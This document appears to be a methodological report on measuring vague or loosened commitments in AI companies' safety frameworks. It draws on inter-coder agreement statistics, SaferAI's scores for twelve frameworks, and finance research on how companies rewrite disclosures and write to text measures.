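Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree on everything, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse.

Suppose two coders answer the question about outsiders for ten invented clauses.

| Clause | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
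| Coder B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

They disagree on clauses 6 and 10, so Dₒ = 2/10 = 0.20. To find Dₑ, put all 20 answers in a hat, 12 of them "yes" and 8 "no", and draw two. The chance that the two differ is

Dₑ = (2 × 12 × 8) / (20 × 19) = 0.505

so α = 1 − 0.20/0.505, or about 0.60. The 19 appears because the first answer drawn isn't returned to the hat. This is how alpha corrects for small samples.

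An agreement rate of 80% therefore becomes an alpha of 0.60, and sources differ on whether that is good enough. It is too low by the common rule of thumb given in *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), that conclusions need an alpha of at least 0.667 and that 0.80 is good evidence of reliability. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which introduces a software package, labels values between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial agreement", but adds that the right threshold may depend on the context. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* attributes the same caveat to Krippendorff, along with a warning that it is often impossible to find a relation between two variables if both come from coding with agreement below 0.7. In a study of vagueness over time, only the vagueness variable has this problem, since the dates of the frameworks don't need to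 be coded.

Ten clauses are too few to test a codebook. If the coders had disagreed only on clause 6, alpha would have been 0.81, so one clause made the difference between a clear pass and a clear failure. Coders who disagree on one clause in five in the long run would, by luck, disagree on at most one of ten clauses about 38% of the time. With 100 clauses, they would disagree on ten or fewer less than 1% of the time.

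Alpha can also be low when one answer is rare, even if the coders are competent. If Coder A answers "yes" for all ten clauses and Coder B for nine of them, they agree on 90% of the clauses, but Dₒ and Dₑ are both 0.10, so alpha is zero. The clauses gave the coders almost no chance to show that they can tell the two answers apart. A set of early frameworks in which nearly every promise was firm would cause the same problem, so the researcher should test the codebook on a mixture of firm and loose clauses.

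With an ordered scale, near misses should count for less than wide ones. Suppose the coders use the six-step obligation scale and score ten clauses as follows:

- Coder A: 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1
- Coder B: 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1

If the numbers are only labels, two mismatches in ten give an alpha of 0.72. If Dₒ and Dₑ are average squared differences, Dₒ is 0.2, Dₑ is 8.6, and alpha is 0.98. Using squared differences treats every step on the scale as equally large, which is doubtful for obligation, but alpha also has a version for ranked categories. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a paper on inconsistent ratings by language models, notes that alpha works with any number of coders and with clauses that a coder skipped.

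A high alpha is evidence that the coding instructions are reproducible, which is what Krippendorff means by the reliability of data, but it isn't evidence of construct validity. If a codebook counted every dated promise as checkable, coders would agree almost perfectly, and "We hope to explore new safeguards by 2028" would be coded as checkable.

### When the documents are the whole population

Most significance tests deal with sampling. A pollster who questions 1,000 voters needs a margin of error because the other voters might have answered differently. A researcher who codes every version of every published framework has left no documents out, so if 14 out of 20 revisions loosened a promise to pause, the share is 70%, with no sampling error.

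A hand-coded percentage can still be wrong, because other coders might have judged some of the revisions differently or because the codebook's definition of loosening might be poor. The researcher can check how much either problem matters. Suppose coders match 40 commitments in two versions of a framework. They agree that 12 became weaker, 5 became stronger and 17 stayed the same, but can't agree whether the other 6 became weaker or stayed the same. Weakened commitments outnumber strengthened ones by 7 if all six stayed the same and by 13 if all six became weaker, so the framework loosened on balance either way. If the conclusion had depended on the six disputed commitments, the researcher would have had to report that the coding could not settle the question.

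The researcher can test definitions the same way. They can count "will consider" as a duty, or leave out commitments that only concern publicity, then recalculate the result and report whether its direction changes.

Significance tests become relevant when the question goes beyond the existing documents, for example whether commercial pressure makes developers loosen their policies, or what the next revision will look like. The published frameworks are then cases of a general process. They are weak evidence about it, partly because there are so few and partly because developers read and borrow from each other's frameworks, so the cases aren't independent.

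### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has hand-coded safety frameworks in much more detail than a yes-or-no checklist would. Its study (Stelling and colleagues, December 2025, revised March 2026) covered the 12 companies that had published a framework after promising one at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

They scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. A score can be 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. They published 780 scores, one for each pair of company and criterion, with the reasons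 for each score and any relevant quotations. The team reviewed more than 100 pages of framework text and wrote more than 100,000 words of commentary.

One criterion is whether a company has an internal process to discover unknown risks. Amazon described its network of red teamers, specialists who probe models for dangerous behavior, as "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Stelling and colleagues scored this 10% because it showed awareness of the idea but did not clearly commit the company to a process.

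The totals range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The last column of the table, added for this report, averages the original scores for the first three areas to show how much the ranking depends on governance.

| Company | Total | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
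| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 17% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 13% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 7% |
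| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

Low totals are partly a product of the yardstick. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and point out that the older industries had decades to develop their practices. A fairer comparison is with what developers have already managed. A company that matched the best score any of the 12 achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. (The study also gives this figure as 51% in places, apparently because one table uses the best single company's score for risk analysis, 28%, where the combined best is 39%.)

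The results also depend on which companies are included. Six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, made the same promise in Seoul and published nothing. Counting them as zeros would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%.

### Discretionary phrases

The scoring rules penalize vague wording, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Stelling and colleagues conclude that most frameworks leave the developer discretion over pausing, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" instead of committing firmly to act under defined conditions. They also find that company executives usually make the final decision. They read the frameworks closely instead of counting phrases, so their conclusion avoids the errors of hedge counts but depends on the readers' judgment.

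They accept that there are reasons for discretion. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work, and a framework can serve as a company's own record of its developing practice. It is much less useful to outsiders who want to hold the company to its commitments.

The scores don't consistently reflect how much discretion a company keeps. Four companies share the highest score, 50%, on the criterion for halting development when safeguards fall short. They include OpenAI, which undertakes to "halt further development" at its highest capability level, and xAI, which "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". xAI's promise is weaker by the study's own rule. xAI may have gained credit because the criterion also covers withdrawing a model already in use, which OpenAI's framework doesn't address. A reader who saw only the scores would still think the two promises equally strong.

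### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues don't report a measure of coder agreement, and their procedure couldn't have produced one. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. The review and revisions make the scores more consistent across companies, but they can't show whether a second team working independently with the same criteria would have given the same scores.

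The scorers also knew whose framework they were scoring. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The study discloses this, and G42 owes its place to a high governance score based partly on facts anyone can look up, such as its named risk committee and annual external audits. An independent scorer would still have been preferable.

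The researchers list subjective scoring as a limitation, since reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage is "partially" addressed (25%) or "moderately" addressed (50%). In the example clause, a coder scoring the criterion for halting development could defend 50% or 75% for the pause in Version 1 and 10% or 25% for the pause in Version 2. Every combination correctly ranks Version 1 higher, but the drop ranges from 25 to 65 points.

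Because every quotation and reason is published, two new coders could fairly easily score a random 100 of the 780 pairs from the quoted passages, with company names removed, and calculate alpha for each area. Until someone does this, large differences such as the one between Anthropic and Cohere deserve far more confidence than the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, which reverses when governance is left out.

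A second limitation is that the criteria reward the presence of a commitment, not its quality. A developer can score well for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that dangerous models never reach it. The scores also don't measure whether developers do what their documents say. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed the company to sharing evaluation results.

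Other scorecards rank some companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only what a framework commits a company to, and that Google DeepMind's framework relied more on discretionary phrasing. This narrow focus is useful for measuring vagueness, because published research and model cards can't raise the score of a loosely worded framework.

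### Versions and revisions

The scores apply to particular versions of the companies' policies. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3 appeared in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so they discuss it without scoring it, and Anthropic's 34% does not describe its current policy. They also scored the successor to OpenAI's original "beta" framework, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and the August 2025 version of xAI's.

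Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers rescored the affected criteria. In both revisions they found commitments that had become less specific or more discretionary, such as xAI's change from "would" to "may". xAI's scores fell on outside checks on safeguards, incident handling and information sharing. Google DeepMind's fell on monitoring safeguards, defining thresholds and risk tolerance, and describing who advises management. Neither company published a clear justification, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the changes were considered corrections or weakened commitments. But Anthropic explained at length why version 3 of its framework dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

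This is direct evidence that some commitments loosened, but weaker evidence about the frameworks as a whole, because the two companies' tables include only changes that lowered a score. A full comparison would also list what each revision added or tightened, and rescore both versions blind.

A change in the total score also doesn't reliably show a change in vagueness. Under the study's weights, a company that dropped a halting policy scored at 50% would lose about 1.6 points from its total. If the same revision created a management risk committee that scored 90%, up from zero, the company would gain about 1.4 points. The total would barely move, although the company had given up its promise to stop. Tracking vagueness therefore requires the score for each commitment rather than the total.

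## Testing the measures against later events

Coders can agree with one another and still share a mistaken idea of vagueness. Researchers have three ways to check human and computer scores against evidence from outside the scoring.

The most direct test of a measure is to compare its scores with the judgments of human readers, as Hope and colleagues did when students rated risk sections for specificity. Agreement suggests that the program measures what people mean by "specificity", but any flaw in the readers' instructions also affects the comparison.

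Researchers can also check whether a score varies as expected with other features of a company or its reports. Brown and Tucker found that companies rewrote more of their text after larger economic changes. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen and colleagues found that reports differed more from the previous year's when they mentioned a change of chief executive or chief financial officer. This is partly true by construction, because announcing such a change requires new words. The paper also links larger changes in the text to more negative wording, but the *Internet Appendix for "Lazy Prices"* reports the opposite relation when it counts only negative words.

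Finally, a score may predict events that had not happened when the company wrote the text, such as a fall in profits or an adverse court ruling. This evidence is harder to dismiss, although researchers who try enough scores on old data will find some that predict well by chance. Successful prediction also doesn't show what a score measures. For example, a count of the word "bankruptcy" probably predicts bankruptcies, but it doesn't measure vagueness.

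### What a share-price response can show

Finance researchers most often test these measures against later moves in the share price. Prices move when investors learn something that changes their estimate of a company's value, so a move after a filing is evidence that the text, or something released at the same time, contained new information. It doesn't show that the text was specific or that it bound the company to anything.

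If a listed AI developer replaced Version 1 of the example clause with Version 2, its share price might rise because investors expected fewer costly pauses, or fall because they feared an accident. The price might not move if investors had never believed the developer would pause. The new clause would be equally vague in all three cases.

Vague sentences can also be informative. In its annual report for 2008, the medical products company Baxter International said additional charges related to its Colleague infusion pumps were possible. A year later the same sentence referred to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". Both versions contain "possible" and "may", name the same product and give no amount, so counts of hedges or named entities would not change. An attentive investor would still have learned that the problem was getting worse.

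### Four scores and one portfolio

Baxter is the main example in *Lazy Prices*. Its report filed on February 23, 2010 mentioned its infusion pump 79 times, up from 28 in the earlier one, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 48 times, also up from 28. The share price did not react. Two months later the New York Times reported that the FDA was tightening its oversight of infusion pumps, and in early May Baxter agreed to a recall. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around the news coverage.

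Cohen and colleagues scored about 87,000 annual and 258,000 quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 by comparing each with the same company's report for the same period a year earlier. Three of their four scores are cosine similarity, Jaccard similarity and edit distance. The fourth counts the words that Microsoft Word's "Track Changes" marks as added, deleted or altered, divides by the average length of the two documents, and rescales the result so that identical documents score 1.

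They then tested each score with an imaginary investment:

1. Sort the companies into five groups, from the most changed text to the least.
2. Put each company's shares into its group's portfolio in the month after it files, and hold them for three months.
3. Buy the group with the least changed text and sell short the group with the most changed. (A short seller borrows shares and sells them, and profits if the price falls.)
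4. Weight companies by market value, so that tiny firms do not drive the result.

The cut-offs between groups came from earlier scores, so an investor could have followed the rule at the time. The table gives returns in percentage points per month. The last column subtracts the return that five standard factors would predict: the overall market, company size, share price relative to book value, recent price trend and ease of trading.

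| Score | Average similarity | Return of unchanged minus changed | After adjusting for five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Jaccard | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Edit distance | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Track Changes | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

All of these gaps are statistically significant, and the larger ones amount to about 6% a year. The much larger figure in the paper's abstract, 1.88 points a month, applies only to changes in the risk section, scored by Jaccard similarity, with every company given equal weight. For the same section and weighting, the result using cosine similarity was not statistically significant, and the Jaccard figure was 1.11 points a month when the sample began in 2003. Cohen and colleagues describe their section-by-section results as "suggestive but not definitive".

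### What happened after the filings

Share prices showed no detectable response in the ten days before or after a filing. Over the next six months, a gap gradually opened between companies that had rewritten their reports and those that had not, and it had not reversed after 18 months. Most of the lasting difference came from the first group, whose shares kept falling behind.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the delay to inattention. They obtained the SEC's download records and identified reports whose readers had also downloaded the previous year's version, presumably to compare the two. According to the *Internet Appendix*, prices fell by about 0.2% within three days of heavily changed reports that had such readers. When heavily changed reports had no such readers, prices did not fall at first but were down by almost 0.3% after 30 days. The return gap was also small and insignificant for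 companies whose reports explicitly compared financial results with the previous year's. This fits the explanation well, although companies that include such comparisons may differ in other ways.

Companies whose reports changed more also had lower operating income, net income and sales relative to their assets two quarters later. When the Jaccard similarity score was one standard deviation lower, quarterly net income was lower by about 0.17% of assets. Cohen and colleagues say that all four similarity scores predicted these outcomes, but the cosine score's relation to net income was not statistically significant, and its relations to operating income and sales were only marginally significant. They also report what they call suggestive evidence that heavier rewriting tended to precede more announcements of major events, more short selling, disappointing earnings and more bankruptcies.

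The similarity scores don't distinguish positive changes from negative ones. They predict bad news because most of the changes companies made were negative, 86% of them when the researchers classified the changes by tone. The positive minority was followed by higher returns. The researchers suggest that shareholder lawsuits are partly responsible for the imbalance, because most of them accuse companies of leaving out bad news. The same score might therefore predict nothing in documents that, unlike annual reports, aren't under this legal pressure.

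Similarity on its own explained less than 0.2% of the differences between companies' monthly returns. A portfolio of hundreds of shares can profit from such a weak signal because luck averages out, but a reader can learn very little about a company's future from one rewritten report.

### Tests on later data

The original data end in 2014, so later years can provide a fair test. Nguyen and Shim applied the Jaccard score to the 1,000 largest American companies from April 1995 to September 2025, sorting them into three groups instead of five and rebalancing every quarter. Companies whose text changed most trailed the whole set by about 1.5% a year, and those whose text changed least beat it by 1.4%. Both results remained significant after adjusting for market, size, value and momentum.

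Most of that period overlaps with the original study, so only the years from 2015 test the finding on new data. In those years, the most changed group trailed by 2.4% a year and the least changed group led by 1.7%, a wider gap than over the full 30 years. As in *Lazy Prices*, prices did not respond sharply to the filings, and the gap kept widening for 12 months.

This is encouraging, because many patterns in share prices fade after researchers publish them. But Nguyen and Shim work for an asset manager that sells investment strategies, so an independent replication would be more convincing. They also acknowledge that the decade may have favored large, established companies, whose wording tends to change little.

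One of their explanations, that investors demand compensation for the uncertainty a rewrite signals, doesn't fit the pattern either. Such compensation would lower the price at first and then raise later returns, but returns after a rewrite were low. Inattention and managers' preference for revealing bad news quietly both fit better.

The embedding scores that predicted share-price crashes are further evidence that rewriting precedes bad news. But none of these tests shows whether the rewritten text was vaguer.

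### Boilerplate before judges and regulators

Court rulings and regulators' letters provide a more direct test, because judges and officials assess the wording itself. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, by Cazier, McMullin and Treu, uses both to test its two measures of boilerplate.

One measure is a shortage of named entities. The researchers counted names, amounts and dates relative to the length of the risk section, then subtracted the figure for the company with the most similar business description. The other measure is wording standard in the industry, based on three-word phrases that occur in 10% to 90% of the industry's risk sections. A sentence counts as standard if it contains at least ten of these phrases, or if they make up at least a tenth of its three-word sequences. By this rule, about 55% of the average risk section is standard wording.

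Cazier and colleagues read published opinions in which judges ruled on companies' requests to dismiss lawsuits over failed forecasts. Their main sample has 144 lawsuits in which the judge said whether the company's warnings were adequate. They also recorded whether the SEC had sent a letter about the risk section for each of about 33,000 company-years between 2005 and 2015, and found that it had for roughly 5% of them.

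| Measure | Judge finds the warnings inadequate | SEC sends a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Few named entities | Less likely | No clear relation |
| Industry-standard wording | No clear relation | Less likely |

Neither measure tracks findings of inadequate disclosure as a critic of boilerplate would expect. Wherever there was a clear relation, the more generic text fared better. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the finding on detail, but the results and the conclusion agree with the table.)

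Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on lack of detail lowered the chance of an adverse ruling by about 14 percentage points. That estimate may well be too large, because it comes from a model with several dozen control variables and only about 240 observations. In a simpler model the underlying coefficient was less than a third as big, though still significant. The effect came mainly from missing names, not missing numbers. Hope and colleagues, by contrast, had found that investors responded mostly to amounts and dates. The entity score therefore combines details that matter to different readers.

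The reasons judges gave help explain the result. In a wider set of 409 opinions, judges most often ruled warnings inadequate because the company had left out an important risk, and broad warnings leave out fewer risks. One judge supported a ruling in Motorola's favor by noting that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Companies that described the right risk in detail might also never have been sued, so the specific warnings that judges saw may often have described the wrong risk.

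Cazier and colleagues read 200 of the SEC's letters and found that the most common request was for more specific information, yet a lack of specific information did not make a letter more likely. They suggest that officials, who review one industry at a time, first notice wording that differs from that of a company's peers and only then ask for detail. Consistent with this, standard wording was no longer related to the letters when the researchers defined it by phrases common to all companies instead of those common to an industry. Even the industry measure had a modest effect, as moving from its 25th to its 75th percentile lowered the chance of a letter by about half a percentage point.

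### Two scores with one name

The two boilerplate measures have a correlation of only 0.22, so either one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A study that reported just one of them as "boilerplate" could conclude that judges care about boilerplate or that they don't, depending on which measure it used.

Scores with nearly identical purposes can differ just as much. In *Lazy Prices*, the correlation between cosine similarity and the Track Changes score is 0.21. Both predicted share returns, but only the Track Changes score clearly predicted net income. Researchers who report that documents have become more repetitive or generic should therefore name the formula and comparison group they used, and show whether another reasonable choice gives the same result.

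### Size and complexity

A score may also predict an event because both depend on the kind of company involved. Large companies with many lines of business have more to report and revise each year, and they attract more scrutiny. In *Lazy Prices*, the companies that changed their text most had an average market value of $3.5 billion, against $2.5 billion for those that changed it least. Cohen and colleagues controlled for size and for changes in document length, compared companies within industries, and still found a gap.

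Complexity can confound these tests, as it did with readability scores, because an acquisition makes a company more complicated and also forces it to rewrite its report. When the researchers excluded companies with mergers, alliances, closures and similar events, the adjusted monthly gap for the Track Changes score fell from 0.51 to 0.29 points and became only marginally significant, while the gap for the cosine score rose from 0.34 to 0.38. Part of the original Track Changes gap probably reflected the events themselves, which investors could have learned about without comparing any text.

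Company size had a much larger effect than wording on the SEC's letters. In Cazier and colleagues' full model, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of size raised the odds of a letter by about 73%, while the same move in standard wording lowered them by about 12%. But the size effect shrank by roughly three-quarters when they looked only at companies that had received an SEC letter of some kind that year, because officials had certainly read those companies' filings. Much of the apparent link between size and inadequate disclosure arose because larger companies were more likely to be reviewed. A count of complaints about safety frameworks would have the same flaw, because the best-known developers have the most readers looking for faults.

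## Firms that write to the measure

Most tests of text scores use documents whose authors had little reason to think about the score. An author who knows the formula and cares about the result can change the words it counts without changing the substance. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for decisions.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, model a company that weighs the gain from flattering wording against the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation. A simpler version shows what happens to a score. Let v be how vague a document really is, and g the amount by which cosmetic edits lower its vagueness score:

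score = v − g

Suppose each point off the score is worth b to the company and the edits cost it (c/2) × g². The company keeps editing until the next point would cost as much as it is worth, which happens at

g = b / c

Editing can change how companies rank because b/c differs between them. If it were the same for every company, all scores would drop equally and the ranking would stay the same. But a company about to sell shares has a high b, and one that shareholders often sue has a high c. Suppose two companies' documents have a true vagueness of 0.6 and 0.5, and only the first company has a reason to edit, which lowers its score by 0.2. The vaguer document then scores 0.4 and looks clearer. Trends can also be misleading. If b rises because more people use the score, the average score falls while the documents stay as vague as before.

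### Companies with machine readers

Cao and colleagues looked for this behavior in 324,607 annual and quarterly reports from 2004 to 2016. They identified which reports computer programs were reading from the SEC's logs, which record the internet address behind each download. They counted an address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day, and they also counted known web crawlers. By this rule, machines made 39% of downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016. Five of the ten heaviest downloaders were quantitative hedge funds, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. The researchers measured a new report's expected machine readership as the average number of machine downloads of the company's reports over the previous four quarters, on a logarithmic scale.

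Companies with more machine readers made their files easier for programs to process. When expected machine readership was one standard deviation higher, files scored 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher on a measure of features such as tables that a program can separate from text. Downloads by other readers had no such relation to the score.

Companies also changed their wording after Loughran and McDonald published their list of negative financial words in 2011, which showed exactly which words many programs count. After 2011, one standard deviation more machine readership was associated with about one fewer listed word per 1,000, compared with an average of 16. Before 2011, the relation was much weaker or absent. Words on the older Harvard list did not show the same decline, and Cao and colleagues suspect that managers were substituting synonyms. Across all companies, the words on the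 2011 list that fell most, among them "restatement", "declined" and "misstatement", appeared 10% to 35% less often than before.

Uncertainty words, weak modals such as "may", and strong modals also fell more at companies with more machine readers. As the model predicts, companies that needed outside finance cut negative words more, and those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less.

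The date of the break is less certain than it appears, because the word list had circulated as a working paper since 2009. Companies also had less bad news to report as the financial crisis receded. The result held after controlling for restructurings, restatements and forced changes of chief executive, but machines download more reports from large, heavily traded companies, which may have changed their style for other reasons. Negative words also predicted share returns less well after 2011. That would happen if companies were gaming the measure, but also if investors had read the research and traded on it.

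Firms can also write to scores that take account of context. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that processes whole sentences. Over the next year or so, companies with more shareholders equipped to use AI reduced, relative to other companies, the share of their sentences that a version of BERT rates as negative.

### The SEC's plain-English rule

Regulators have published style standards for companies, whereas hedge funds never told companies which words to avoid. From October 1998 the SEC required companies to write the cover page, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in plain English, and in 2005 it extended the rules to periodic reports, according to IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016). The SEC's instructions cover matters of style, such as using short sentences and concrete words.

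McClane (2018, *Regulating Substance Through Form*) measured compliance in 2,255 IPO prospectuses. A program counted how often each prospectus followed or broke the SEC's instructions, then standardized the counts and combined them into a score. Scores rose steeply from January 1998, when the SEC announced the rule, and peaked in mid-2000. Sections the rule didn't cover also improved. Scores then fell gradually in every section except the one on how the company will use the money it raises, and the MD&A ended well below its starting level.

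Boilerplate, which McClane measured by similarity to recent prospectuses in the same industry, also fell after the rule took effect and rose again from 2003. That year the SEC issued guidance aimed at boilerplate in the MD&A, but boilerplate there increased, if anything, more than in other sections. McClane suggests that the extra scrutiny made lawyers more cautious, so they reused wording the SEC had already accepted. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's new requirements, introduced at about the same time, may also have contributed.

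Loughran and McDonald (2014) likewise conclude in *Regulation and financial disclosure* that the rule changed how managers wrote both annual reports and prospectuses. Companies were more likely to improve the style of their annual reports before issuing shares, as the model predicts when b is high.

These results show that companies can follow a list of style instructions, at least for a few years. They are weaker evidence about vagueness. McClane describes the instruction most relevant to commitments, to use concrete words, as hard to assess mechanically. According to Loughran and McDonald, the SEC has considered using the Fog index to find badly written filings. A company could have escaped attention by splitting its sentences.

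### Minimum reading scores for insurance policies

American states went further and wrote a number into law. NAIC's *Life and Health Insurance Policy Language Simplification Model Act* (1995) is a template for state laws that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners first adopted in 1978. It requires a score of at least 40 on the Flesch reading-ease test, where higher means easier:

Flesch = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

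Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45 on the Flesch reading ease test, under section 627.4145 of its statutes (Florida Senate, *Readable language in insurance policies*, 2023). New York's Insurance Law also requires 45, according to FindLaw, and Maine requires 50 (Maine Legislature, *Minimum policy language simplification standards*).

The counting rules make the score easy to raise. In both the model act and Florida's law, a semicolon or colon ends a sentence. Suppose a policy averages 30 words per sentence and scores 30. If the insurer changes a comma in the middle of each sentence to a semicolon, the average drops to 15 words and the score rises by about 15 points, enough to meet Florida's minimum without changing a word. Insurers may also leave medical terms and any word the policy defines out of the count, so they can remove a long word from it by adding a long sentence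 that defines the word. Vague wording can also meet the minimum without these changes. For example, the invented clause "We may refuse any claim if we see fit" scores about 94.

Insurance Journal's *I’m not convinced the readability laws work* (2019) similarly complains that the laws do not address what policies say. It is an opinion column and does not measure policies before and after the laws. Such measurements seem rare, so the laws are better evidence of how legislators define readability than of whether that definition helped policyholders.

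### Drafting with language models

Gaming a score used to take some knowledge of the formula. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that investor-relations departments test drafts on algorithms before publication. A language model makes this much easier, because a drafter can ask for 20 versions of a clause, score them all and publish the best one. In the model above, this lowers c, so every company edits more.

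There is still little direct evidence. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generative AI in Accounting*, review six early studies of generative AI in accounting, where it is now used to prepare regulatory filings. Huang, in *AI Writes the Disclosure, Reads the Disclosure, then Votes on the Disclosure*, summarizes an argument by Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University that companies feel pressure to sound certain and avoid "might" and "could", whether or not their results justify it, because AI readers flag evasive language. The summary gives no figures, but the argument is plausible because companies had already cut weak modals when the readers were simpler programs.

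If Bar-Hava is right, a fall in hedge words since about 2023 could reflect new drafting tools instead of firmer claims. A study of hedging over time would need to check whether the claims themselves had changed.

### Which measures are cheapest to game

The table ranks the measures from easiest to hardest to game, based on a rough judgment of how much effort the edit takes and how much freedom or legal safety the author gives up. Except where noted, each edit starts from Version 2 of the example clause.

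| Measure | Edit | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Add "From March 2027," at the start | 0% | 3.4% |
| Weak modals | Change "may approach" to "approaches" and "may publish" to "publish" | 7.7% | 0% |
| Fog index | Split the first sentence after "threshold" | 12.9 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to the previous version (cosine) | Loosen Version 1 by changing only its first "will" to "may", instead of rewriting it as Version 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
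| Boilerplate, if "that appropriate safeguards work" is a common phrase | Change "appropriate" to "suitable" | 81% | 0% |
| Language-model rating | Generate many versions and keep the best-rated | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Coded obligation and precision of the pause | Promise to pause for exactly one hour if a model meets the threshold | 3 and 1 | 6 and 5 |

Adding a date takes seconds and doesn't commit the firm to anything. Deleting "may" is almost as easy, but in an annual report it can turn a cautious forecast into a false one, and shareholders can sue. To shorten the average sentence, the author has to split sentences throughout the document. Keeping a document similar to its previous version limits how much the author can change in one revision. To avoid boilerplate, the author must first find out which phrases other firms use, but changing one word can then be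 enough to stop a whole sentence from counting as boilerplate.

Coded scores are the hardest to game because the author has to promise something. A promise to pause for only an hour is nearly worthless, but any reader can see that.

### When writing to the measure helps

Writing to raise a score also improves a document when the easiest way to raise the score is to do what readers want, such as making tables that software can parse. Where companies had more machine readers, the first profitable trade after a filing came about 13 to 22 seconds sooner, so information reached prices faster. However, the gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which suggests that investors without such software were at a disadvantage.

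Plain English also has some support. McClane suggests that drafting clearly may force a company to examine its disclosures and so produce more information. Companies that complied less with the rules sold their shares at a larger discount to the market price, as those with more boilerplate did in McClane's 2019 study, but the link with the plain-English score itself was not statistically significant. Compliance did not noticeably raise legal fees or delay deals. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership, an experiment by Kristina Rennekamp found that readers put more trust in a press release edited to the SEC's standards. But clear writing would presumably also make readers trust empty promises more.

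The effect of writing to a measure depends largely on whether outsiders can verify the text. *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, by Cao, Liang and Moon, argues that machine readers may reduce managers' discretion over financial statements, which are easier to verify than style. The same reasoning applies to deadlines. If a program counts every date, a developer can raise its score by writing "From March 2027." If the program counts only deadlines attached to a "will," the developer has a reason to add "within 30 days" to a firm promise to publish, which would help outsiders whatever the motive.

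### Defenses

The simplest defense is to keep the criteria secret. Cao and colleagues note that people can game any rule they can observe or partly reverse-engineer, so the scoring tool has to be secret too. The Bog index's word ratings are proprietary, for example, but anyone can buy the software and test a draft. But secrecy prevents other researchers from checking a score, and a regulator can hardly punish a company for breaking an unpublished rule. As a compromise, a researcher can publish the definition of a checkable commitment in advance and the exact word lists and prompts only after scoring. This works only once, because companies can then read the lists and prompts before writing their next documents.

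A second word list can help detect gaming. If hedges on a published list become rarer while unpublished synonyms become more common, firms are probably avoiding the listed words. The comparison between the new negative list and the Harvard list works this way, although both were public.

Using several measures at once is weaker than it sounds if all of them are cheap to game. This invented rewrite of Version 2 defeats three together:

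> "This rule takes effect in March 2027. If a model nears the biological-weapons threshold, we will consider a pause until we judge its safeguards sound. We publish some findings."

It has the same entity score as Version 1 (3.4%) and also has no weak modals, but its Fog index is 5.2, down from 9.9. The developer still only has to consider a pause. Combining measures helps when at least one requires judgment. Florida's law also forbids unnecessarily obscure wording and requires an officer of the insurer to certify that the policy complies. In New York, the policy must be "clear and coherent", and the state's superintendent must approve it.

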